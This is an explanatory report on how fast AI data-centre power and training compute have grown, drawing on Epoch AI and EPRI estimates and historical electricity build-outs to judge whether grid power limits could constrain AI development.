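# How fast AI data-centre power and compute can grow, and whether power limits can govern AI

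## Power, energy and compute: the units and the question

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data and run software. A growing share of them exists to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, which takes many thousands of specialised chips running side by side. The largest AI sites now need as much electricity as a city, and data-centre demand is growing much faster than the grids that serve it. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity that year, with faster growth at AI-focused sites, while world electricity demand rose 3%. Capacity has grown faster still. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Nikita Ostrovsky, a writer for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the power data centres require has roughly doubled every year.

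Growth at that pace cannot last long, and how long it can last is a forecasting question. The mismatch also matters for policy, because it offers an apparent opportunity to anyone who wants AI development to be slower or more closely supervised. If developers need electricity that grids are slow to supply, limiting their grid power might limit AI itself. Whether it would depends on how closely computation is tied to electricity use.

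### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy in an hour and 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand GWh each) in a year. Grid planners worry mostly about power, because lines, transformers and power stations must handle the year's highest load, however briefly it lasts. Annual statistics mostly report energy in TWh. Converting between the two requires an assumption about how heavily the equipment is used. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI chips, models and data centres, estimates that large AI sites use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

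The capacity figure depends on what it includes. An Nvidia H100, the field's standard reference chip, has a rated draw of 700 watts. Epoch AI's guide *Estimation* notes that a server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because its other processors, memory and networking gear need power too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates adds about 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers. This brings IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware alone needs, to about 1,450 watts per chip. At a site run by Google or Amazon, cooling and electrical losses add perhaps 20%, so the whole facility needs about 1,740 watts per chip.

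Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies (the "hyperscalers") and 1.4 for everyone else. Annual averages are lower because cooling uses the most power on hot afternoons; Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Across the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks, IT power totals 15.1 GW and facility power totals 19.6 GW, a difference of 4.5 GW. If one article lists a data centre at 0.9 GW and another lists it at 1.1 GW, the first is probably giving IT power and the second facility power.

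Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Multiplying those two figures, then multiplying by 2.03 for the rest of the computing hardware, 1.2 for the building, and 0.75 because chips in training draw less than their peak, gives a total of about 310 gigawatt-hours. A facility drawing one gigawatt would use that much in 13 days.

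### Counting computation

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are elementary arithmetic operations. "Training compute" is the total FLOP used to train one model. Frontier models, the most advanced of their time, have recently taken around 10²⁶ FLOP. Ostrovsky calculates that if every person on Earth did one operation a second, this would take about 400 million years. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which relates to FLOP as power relates to energy.

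Analysts compare different chips by converting their computing capacity into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI sets at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for numbers stored in 8 bits. The same chip performs about half as many operations, close to 10¹⁵ per second, with the more precise 16-bit numbers that most developers used until recently. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses the 8-bit format. A FLOP total given without a format is therefore uncertain by a factor of two, even without other errors.

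### The growth identity

The computation that a training run performs equals the power it draws, times the operations its hardware gets from each unit of electricity, times how long it runs. Growth rates multiply in the same way:

compute growth = growth in power × growth in hardware efficiency × growth in running time

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an electricity-industry research body, wrote with Epoch AI, rearranges the formula to solve for power. If training compute grows fourfold a year, while runs get 26% longer and chips do 40% more computation per watt each year, power must grow about 2.27-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4). That is close to the growth EPRI and Epoch AI found when they estimated the power of training clusters directly.

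The identity is exact if "efficiency" means operations actually performed per unit of electricity actually used. Analysts usually have only the manufacturers' rated figures, which don't capture changes in how fully developers use their chips. Epoch AI found a slight upward trend in that use, a factor of about 1.1 a year, in the 22 models for which it had data. The identity is less reliable for forecasting because, as EPRI concedes, its terms affect each other. Better chips may lead a developer to train a bigger model on the same electricity. A developer who cannot lengthen its training runs may build a larger cluster or settle for less compute.

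A cap on gigawatts limits only the power term. The identity also leaves out algorithmic efficiency, which improves as better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance. These improvements would continue on a fixed set of chips.

### From watts to FLOP

To turn a building into a quantity of training compute, one multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

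Utilisation here is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so large runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI, or 30–40%, according to EPRI. Utilisation is largely unrelated to the share of its rated power that a chip draws, and an H100 can run at three quarters of its peak wattage while doing a third of its peak arithmetic.

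Take the data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reconstructs its growth from satellite images, regulatory filings and press reports, largely by noting when buildings get roofs and generators. By March 2026 sixteen buildings were running, with about 686,000 H100-equivalents on 910 megawatts (MW) of IT power. With the usual 1.2 for the building, that is a site of about 1.1 GW. Round the chips to 700,000, give each 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, assume 35% utilisation, and let the whole site work on one model for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

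700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so New Carlisle could complete four runs of that size in a hundred days.

Counted in chip-hours, though, the answer is nearly seven, since 700,000 chips running for 100 days make 1.7 billion H100-hours, against 246 million for Grok 4. The estimates for Grok 4 imply that each chip delivered about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while the New Carlisle calculation assumes 3.5 × 10¹⁴. xAI may have run its chips at more than 35% utilisation, or done part of the work in 8-bit numbers. Or one of the Grok 4 estimates may be off, since both rely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Errors of this size are normal, and even estimates labelled "confident" in Epoch AI's model database may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

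The example is also hypothetical because developers avoid giving a whole site to one model for a hundred days. They need chips for experiments and for serving users (called inference). In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more, and he did not expect such a run before 2027. The formula gives a consistent result, since 200,000 H100s would need about 165 days for that run on the New Carlisle assumptions. So 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is the most the site could do for one model in a hundred days, given those assumptions, and is weak evidence of how Anthropic uses the site.

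As a rule of thumb, a gigawatt of facility power for 100 days gives about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute per watt improves with every generation of chips. The first seven buildings at New Carlisle need about 1.33 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. The fourteen that Epoch AI expects in 2028, with Amazon's next chip, would need about 0.96 kilowatts, giving nearly 40% more compute per watt.

### The present scale

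Data centres of all kinds used about 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which relies on International Energy Agency figures. That is an average draw of 55 GW. AI-focused sites accounted for 155 TWh, or about 18 GW. S&P Global's total for the same year is about 60% higher, largely because it includes cryptocurrency mining. Data centres' share of electricity is much higher in some places than worldwide, at about 5% in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

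AI looks larger when measured by power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other overhead. The 30 GW and 18 GW figures can both be right, because 18 GW is an average over 2025 and 30 GW is based on the stock of chips at the end of that year, after fast growth. The 30 GW estimate also assumes that all the chips run at full power at once.

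Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle as the largest single site in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 MW on average. About 80% of Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's actual power could easily be 800 MW or 1,400 MW. New Carlisle ranks third by computing capacity, with 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the Memphis site of xAI's successor SpaceXAI, has about 1.1 million on 946 MW because its chips do more computation per watt.

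### Reference classes and compute governance

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one to base a forecast on. The choice of class often determines the forecast. Someone who extends AI's own recent trend is using a class with one member. EPRI puts AI capacity in the United States at about 5 GW in 2025 and the country's entire generating capacity at about 1,300 GW. If AI capacity doubled every year, it would reach about that total by 2033. A forecaster who doubts that this will happen has to use another class, perhaps whole countries in the decades when their electricity use grew fastest, or single industries that suddenly needed a great deal of power. Each class gives a different ceiling, and none of them contains anything quite like an AI data centre.

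Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring who has computing power, attaching conditions to its use, or limiting access to it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why compute attracts regulators more than the other ingredients of AI do. Large-scale AI work is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in one place. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, while data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from anyone. A few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Compute can also be counted, and lawmakers have already made use of this. The European Union's AI Act relies on a threshold of training compute, a quantity that Epoch AI calls a useful proxy for what a model can do.

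Insiders can count AI compute more accurately than outsiders can. Amazon knows how many chips it has at New Carlisle, and Anthropic knows how long each run lasted and in what number format. An outside analyst has to estimate from roofs and permits, with an uncertainty of a factor of two or three. Ownership is becoming more concentrated, however. Epoch AI finds that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the owners are often not the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A utility can meter the load of a rented site, but it can't tell from the reading whose models are on the chips.

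## Measured growth of AI compute and power

Epoch AI tracks AI computing at several scales, from a single training run to every AI chip sold worldwide. The growth rates it reports range from about 2.5-fold to fivefold a year, and a forecast depends heavily on which rate it uses. Over three years, fivefold growth multiplies compute by 125, while 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by about 16.

### Training runs

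Training compute has grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold, it doubles about every five months. The power used by the largest training runs has grown more slowly, at 2.2-fold a year, because newer chips do more work per watt and developers have trained for longer. By 2025, according to Epoch AI, the largest runs drew more than 100 MW.

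Both rates describe the years up to early 2025 much better than 2026. Epoch AI concedes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has little data after early 2025 on closed models, whose developers keep the details private. Its largest known run is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing four- or fivefold a year from there, some developer would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the start of 2026 and reached 3–5 × 10²⁷ by the end of the year. No public estimate shows a run of that size. Josh You expected that nobody would reach 10²⁷ before 2027, which implies that the record would take at least a year and a half to double.

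Grok 4 may have been unusually large for its date, in which case a gap before a larger model appears would still fit the trend. Developers may also have trained larger models without publishing enough to estimate their compute. Public evidence is not enough to distinguish these explanations from a real slowdown in final training runs, so extending the four- to fivefold rate into late 2026 is an assumption.

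### Supercomputers, 2019 to 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. It defines an AI supercomputer as any system of AI chips that had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it began operating. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI reports that their power needs roughly doubled each year and their purchase cost doubled every 13 months.

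The dataset covers only 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, judging by chip production and sales. The largest machines attract attention, so this gap matters less for a series about them than it would for a world total. The choice of starting point may matter more. In January 2019 the most power-hungry AI supercomputer was Summit, a 13 MW machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, at 280 MW, more than 20 times as much, according to Epoch AI. Growth between those two machines works out to only about 1.6-fold a year, well below the annual doubling across the wider set of leading systems. Starting from Summit lowers the growth rate because it was exceptionally large for its time.

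### The largest single sites

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Google's Papillion site was the largest that August, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 passed it within weeks, with 100,000. By late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000, nearly ten times Papillion's capacity 21 months earlier.

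Epoch AI estimated the growth rate by fitting a line to the logarithm of capacity, using only the largest site at each date. This left only ten data points, each of them an estimate. Epoch AI expects that for 80% of these record-holding sites, the true capacity is within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate and the true opening date is within three months. When it randomly varied the data by similar amounts and refitted the line 1,000 times, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold at the 5th percentile to 5.1-fold at the 95th. Epoch AI presents this range as an illustration, not a true confidence interval.

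The points are rough. The estimate for Colossus 2, the current record holder, is 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI (2026) gives a figure of 1.5 million in November, more than a third higher.

The dataset is also incomplete. In March 2026 its sites held about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI searched for the largest sites first, so it thinks it has missed few sites bigger than those it lists, but it concentrated on the United States and may have missed one abroad. A large omission is less likely because 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

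Power at the largest site has grown more slowly than compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a 2.3-fold increase each year.

Neither record will rise smoothly. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two very large sites should then open within weeks of each other. The data-centre company QTS is building one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and the other, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should have 3.7 million by January 2028. Growth from Papillion's 80,000 to Hyperion's 3.7 million would average 3.1-fold a year over nearly three and a half years, which is close to the measured rate, although the fitted line gives about 5 million for January 2028. Epoch AI warns that construction dates are more likely to be delayed than brought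 forward.

### Chips sold worldwide

The broadest data series counts AI chips as manufacturers sell them. Epoch AI derives the numbers from company revenues, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. It estimates that quarterly sales, measured in H100-equivalents, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

In 2023 they grew about sixfold. ChatGPT had set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, whose sales rose from about 32,000 in the last quarter of 2022 to about 422,000 a year later. An earlier fit by Epoch AI gave 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The two fits share much of their data and differ mostly because only the earlier one includes the 2023 surge, so the lower rate is better for a forecaster who thinks that year was a one-off.

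Growth may have slowed further in the newest quarters, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chips, Rubin, by the quarter that ended in July 2026, so the slowdown may reflect a gap between chip generations. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments of computing capacity from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

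These estimates are more certain for some chipmakers than for others. For Nvidia's H100 in late 2023, the 90% range runs from about 356,000 to 501,000 chips. Epoch AI labels some of its Amazon figures speculative and warns against taking its ranges for Huawei's chips too literally. The data cover sales rather than installations, and a chip may wait months for a building with power. Epoch AI does not account for the retirement of old chips, which is reasonable as long as each year's new chips far outweigh those that wear out.

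Spending data support the 2.5-fold rate. The biggest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5. The match is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for land, buildings and power equipment. Still, the figures show that somewhat more of the growth comes from extra money than from better chips.

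### Why the rates differ

| Series | Period | Growth in compute per year | Growth in power per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 2020 to early 2025 | 4–5× | 2.2× |
| OpenAI's total capacity | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4× | 3× |
| Largest single site | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× |
| World stock of AI chips | 2025 | 3× | no estimate |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 2× |
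| AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | no estimate |

Part of the spread comes from the different periods. Most of the rest comes from the leading developers and the largest sites taking a growing share of the world's chips.

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its capacity over time in units of power. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts those figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years. The 2025 estimate has a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

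The world's stock of AI chips tripled over 2025, to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold. OpenAI's capacity grew faster, from about 6% of all the AI compute ever sold to about 9%. Its share of working chips was higher, at 10–15%, because many of the chips sold were not yet running. Anthropic is probably growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

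Single sites show the same pattern on a smaller scale. At the end of 2024, the largest site held about 1.5% of all chips sold, and a year later it held about 2.3%. The record for a single site could rise faster than the world total because the site's owner was putting a growing share of the world's chips there.

AI developers cannot increase their share of the world's computing power indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) used about 6 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, well under half of the world's working AI chips. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. From then on they could grow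 only about as fast as chip production. This calculation is an illustration, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for individual developers tentative, but developers growing faster than the world total would reach this limit from any starting share, and sooner from a higher one.

The leading developers' fourfold growth can thus last only while other users give up their share. Forecasts of world electricity demand should start from chip sales. The faster rate works for a few years when forecasting the compute behind one company's models, but it will probably fall towards the slower one.

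The stock of chips is also still adjusting to the slowdown in sales growth. When sales growth falls, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because it is still small compared with each new year's chips. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, in which the stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

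The compute used in a training run can grow faster than the developer's total compute, because the run can last longer or use a larger share of the developer's chips. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. In 2024 research took more than half, and most of that research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Final runs use a small and variable share of a developer's compute, so their size is a poor measure of the total.

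### Compute, power and chip efficiency

Dividing growth in compute by growth in power should give growth in hardware efficiency, as long as running time plays no part. At the largest single site, compute doubles every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, and power doubles every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. This implies that efficiency grows about 1.4-fold a year, which matches the 40% annual improvement that Epoch AI and EPRI found for leading AI chips. A wider set of chips used for machine learning improved by 26% a year.

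The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI estimates most sites' computing capacity by multiplying their power capacity by the efficiency of the chips each company usually buys, so dividing compute by power mostly gives back the chip figures that went in. The site data is also noisy enough to hide a real disagreement. Compute growth could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold, so the implied efficiency gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a doubling each year. In addition, the site with the most compute is often not the one with the most power.

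The other series are about as consistent. The performance of leading supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their power doubled, which implies efficiency gains of 25% a year, close to the figure for the wider set of chips. The compute used in training runs also depends on how long they last. Annual growth of 2.2-fold in power, 40% in efficiency and 26–50% in run length implies that compute grows 3.9- to 4.6-fold a year, compared with a measured four- to fivefold.

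The 40% annual gain in efficiency is an average over many chips, and individual generations differ from it. By Epoch AI's figures, the B200, Nvidia's next main chip after the H100, draws up to 1,200 watts against the H100's 700 and does about 2.5 times the work, so it needs about 475 watts per H100-equivalent. That is a 47% gain in efficiency, or about 19% a year, because the two chips went on sale more than two years apart. The B300 that followed is less efficient than the B200. It does the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic on 1,400 watts, or about 554 watts per H100-equivalent. Google's TPU v7 needs only about 410 watts. A site's efficiency therefore depends on which company's chips it uses, and a forecast that assumes a 40% gain every year may be too optimistic for a company that buys mainly from Nvidia.

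Moving to lower-precision number formats also reduces the energy needed per operation, but in past cycles developers took three to four years to adopt a new format widely.

### Extrapolating to 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI used these trends to estimate that the largest single training run will draw 4–16 GW in 2030. They put four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute into the growth identity and solved for power.

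They expect compute and efficiency to stay on trend. They argue that advances in algorithms have not slowed spending on compute so far, and that the newer practice of training models to reason through trial and error will also need plenty of compute.

EPRI and Epoch AI assume that training runs will lengthen by only 10–20% a year, down from 26–50%. Many runs now last more than 100 days, and five more years of growth at the earlier rates would stretch a 100-day run to between 10 months and two years. Few developers would wait that long, because a model can be out of date within a year. At the assumed rates, a 100-day run would last 160–250 days by 2030.

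A developer that still wants the same growth in compute must then run more chips at once, which takes more power. Suppose that each year compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency improves by 40%. If runs lengthen by 38% a year, the middle of the historical range, power must grow 2.3-fold a year. If they lengthen by 15%, it must grow 2.8-fold.

The published range for power growth is 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The low end is the historical growth rate of training power, and the high end comes from the model in which shorter training runs lead developers to use larger clusters. From about 100 MW in 2025, a little under five years of growth gives about 4 GW at the lower rate and about 16 GW at the higher rate.

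The range therefore depends mainly on what developers would do if they could not lengthen their training runs. They might build larger clusters, as the upper end assumes, or accept slower growth in compute, which would keep power near or below its historical trend. The lack of any known run above 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is mild evidence for slower growth. Existing plans also fit the lower end better. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028.

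A training run can be split across several sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across multiple campuses, and Epoch AI has sketched how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI thinks developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

### Inference capacity

FLOP/s measures only arithmetic speed, but serving a model also requires storing and moving data. An AI agent working through a long task, such as fixing a large program, keeps a record of everything it has read and done. For each new piece of text, the chip has to fetch much of that record from memory. The chip's memory capacity, and how fast it can read from memory and exchange data with neighbouring chips, may then matter more than its arithmetic speed.

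Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model is doing agentic work. In the standard workload, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026), the model already has 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of context in memory, and each request adds about 1,000 new ones.

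Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all AI chips sold to date. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, their capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, the B300 and the GB200 and GB300 systems built from them. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips accounted for half of the world's peak arithmetic but about 73% of its capacity for agentic inference. On the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, an improved H100, although the GB300's peak arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as high.

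The GB300's chip is rated at twice the power of an H200, so per watt it does only about 1.25 times as much arithmetic but could serve about four times as many agents. A forecast of how much AI a gigawatt can run will therefore be much too low if it relies on FLOP alone, at least for this kind of work. The fourfold figure should not be applied to training, which depends more on arithmetic, or to models answering short questions, which would gain less from the extra memory.

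The index measures what hardware could do in principle, without accounting for software quality or model design. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The 4.6-fold growth holds if older chips fall short by a similar proportion, but real growth was lower if they come closer to their predicted throughput because their software has had longer to mature.

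Epoch AI does not expect the pace to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, already less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The gain from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, and Epoch AI models the next gain, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, at only about 2.2 times.

### Limits outside the trend lines

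None of these series includes a limit on supply. Each records what companies bought and built while chips, money and electricity were available, so extending the trend assumes that those conditions will continue. EPRI and Epoch AI say that their 2030 estimate does not model power bottlenecks in detail and that its upper end may not be feasible.

Limits on spending could slow the growth of AI compute without any earlier sign in the trend. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of the United States' economic output. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, total spending would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold annually, even as compute gets cheaper. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

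Current construction plans fall short of the power trend. If the largest site's power doubled every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW in November 2026, it would reach about 3.6 GW by the second quarter of 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site planned for that date, would reach less than two thirds of that. Epoch AI lists a site only once construction has started, so a company could still add a bigger one, but it would have to build several gigawatts of capacity and find the electricity for it in about 18 months.

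## What the history of electricity growth suggests

A forecaster who doubts that AI developers will keep getting the electricity they want can look at how fast people have added electricity before. The forecaster takes the usual result in similar past cases as a first estimate, then adjusts it for whatever is special about the new one. Starting with past cases makes it harder to accept a developer's plans without asking how similar plans turned out.

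The growth of AI's power use could be compared with at least three kinds of past growth in electricity: whole national grids, national campaigns to build one kind of power station, and single new uses of electricity that grew from nothing to a visible share of national supply. Applied to the United States, these comparisons give estimates of AI's average power draw at the end of 2030 from about 70 GW to about 250 GW. Even the highest estimate is about half of what annual doubling would require.

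A forecaster also has to choose between typical and extreme cases. Most grids grow slowly in most years, so average growth is a poor guide to what a country could do if it tried. The famous build-outs are the relevant cases for judging what grids can do under pressure, but people remember them because they were exceptional, and most efforts will fall short of them.

### Whole grids

Hannah Ritchie's *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* tracks US electricity generation since 1950. In most years of the 1950s and 1960s it grew by more than 5%, and often by close to 10%. At 7% a year, generation doubles in about a decade. Growth fell to 3–4% in most years of the 1970s and 1980s and to about 2% in the 1990s. From about 2005, generation stayed roughly flat for 15 years or more.

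The early boom was fast in percentage terms but added only about 40 TWh a year, because the grid was small. From the 1970s to the 1990s the country added close to 100 TWh a year, with the highest average in the 1970s. The yearly addition stayed about the same over those decades, so the percentage growth rate fell as the base grew.

US electricity demand is growing again. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, it rose 2.1% in 2025 and should grow by nearly 2% a year to 2030, with data centres causing about half of the increase. Growth of 2% is well under half the rates of the 1950s, but on a grid of about 4,400 TWh it adds about 90 TWh a year, close to the largest amount the country has ever added year after year.

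Ritchie also tested a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that US electricity demand will grow 3.5% a year to 2040. That percentage rate would have been ordinary in the 1970s, but it would require the country to add 150 to 250 TWh every year. The US has added more than 150 TWh in a few years, though those were often rebounds from a sharp fall the year before.

Chinese electricity demand has grown much faster. According to the IEA, it grew 6.5% a year over the past decade, nearly doubling, and 5% in 2025. The IEA expects growth of 4.9% a year to 2030, which would add as much demand as the whole European Union has today. That is roughly 550 TWh a year on a grid of about 10,000 TWh, more than five times the largest annual increase the US has sustained, on a grid a little over twice as large.

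World electricity demand was 28,600 TWh in 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. That would add about 1,050 TWh a year, equivalent to 120 GW of constant load, and the increase includes demand from factories, electric vehicles and air conditioners as well as AI.

### Percentages or terawatt-hours

Forecasts of US grid growth are much more optimistic if they use past percentage growth rather than past growth in terawatt-hours. Growth of 8% a year, normal in the 1950s, would add 352 TWh a year today, more than three times the 100 TWh a year that the country added at its peak.

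The case for percentages is that a country's ability to build grows with its economy and its electricity industry. A bigger grid has more engineers, more suppliers and more revenue to borrow against. China's growth has exceeded 100 TWh a year several times over, so that figure cannot be close to a physical limit for a large country.

The case for measuring growth in terawatt-hours is that the factories that make the equipment and the crews that install it are sized to recent orders, and they can't triple their output just because the grid is large. US experience from the 1970s to the 1990s seems to fit, since the annual addition stayed near 100 TWh as the grid kept growing. However, American customers in those decades wanted only about that much more electricity each year, so the steady additions may reflect demand rather than how much the industry could build.

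Absolute growth is probably a better guide than percentage growth for the next two or three years, because suppliers start from their present output. Over a decade, suppliers can expand, so percentage growth becomes a more reasonable guide.

### National build-outs

A country can also concentrate on one kind of power station, as American utilities did with nuclear reactors in the late 1960s. A quarter of the steam-driven capacity they announced in 1965 was nuclear, and the share rose sharply the next year, according to the magazine Resources. Even the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company that generated three quarters of its electricity from coal, ordered two reactors totalling more than 2,000 MW.

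Most of the resulting plants opened in the 1970s. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2010* lists 7.0 GW of nuclear capacity in 1970 and 50.8 GW in 1978. Over those eight years, utilities added an average of about 5.5 GW a year, with a peak of 9.2 GW in 1974, and nuclear power's share of US generation rose from 1.4% to 12.5%.

These figures overstate how much constant load the reactors could serve. A data centre may run day and night, but in 1978 the reactors produced only 64.5% of what they would have at full power all year. Their annual output rose by about 255 TWh over the eight years, or 32 TWh a year, enough to supply about another 3.6 GW of constant load each year. A comparable effort today would cover a small part of the annual growth in AI's power demand.

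Percentage growth also slowed long before the programme ended. Nuclear capacity grew about 40% a year from 1970 to 1975 and about 11% a year from 1975 to 1978. Utilities added 6.1 GW a year in the first period and 4.5 GW a year in the second, so most of the percentage decline came from the larger base.

A forecast from that period shows how long an extrapolation can look right. Physics Today reported that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw both nuclear weapons and civilian reactors, expected the country's 15 GW of nuclear capacity to grow more than 40-fold by 1990. That would have been some 600 GW, about half of all generating capacity. The forecast implied growth of about 23% a year, which would have brought capacity to about 50 GW in 1978, close to the actual 50.8 GW.

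By then, however, utilities wanted fewer reactors. They cancelled 40 orders in the four years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and another 61 afterwards, according to The Wilson Quarterly. By the mid-1980s, 86 plants supplied about 14% of US electricity. The public record of operating plants had not shown the change because utilities had decided to build each plant years earlier. Data centres opening in 2027 likewise reflect developers' earlier decisions.

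France's state-led reactor programme, launched after the 1973 oil shock, went faster than the American one relative to the size of the grid. In the United States, private companies led another build-out around 2000, mostly of gas-fired plants, but they added capacity faster than demand grew and built more than customers needed. This overbuilding helped bankrupt Calpine and NRG Energy, two large independent power producers, according to the MishTalk blog post *Electricity Costs Are Soaring and AI Will Make Matters Worse*.

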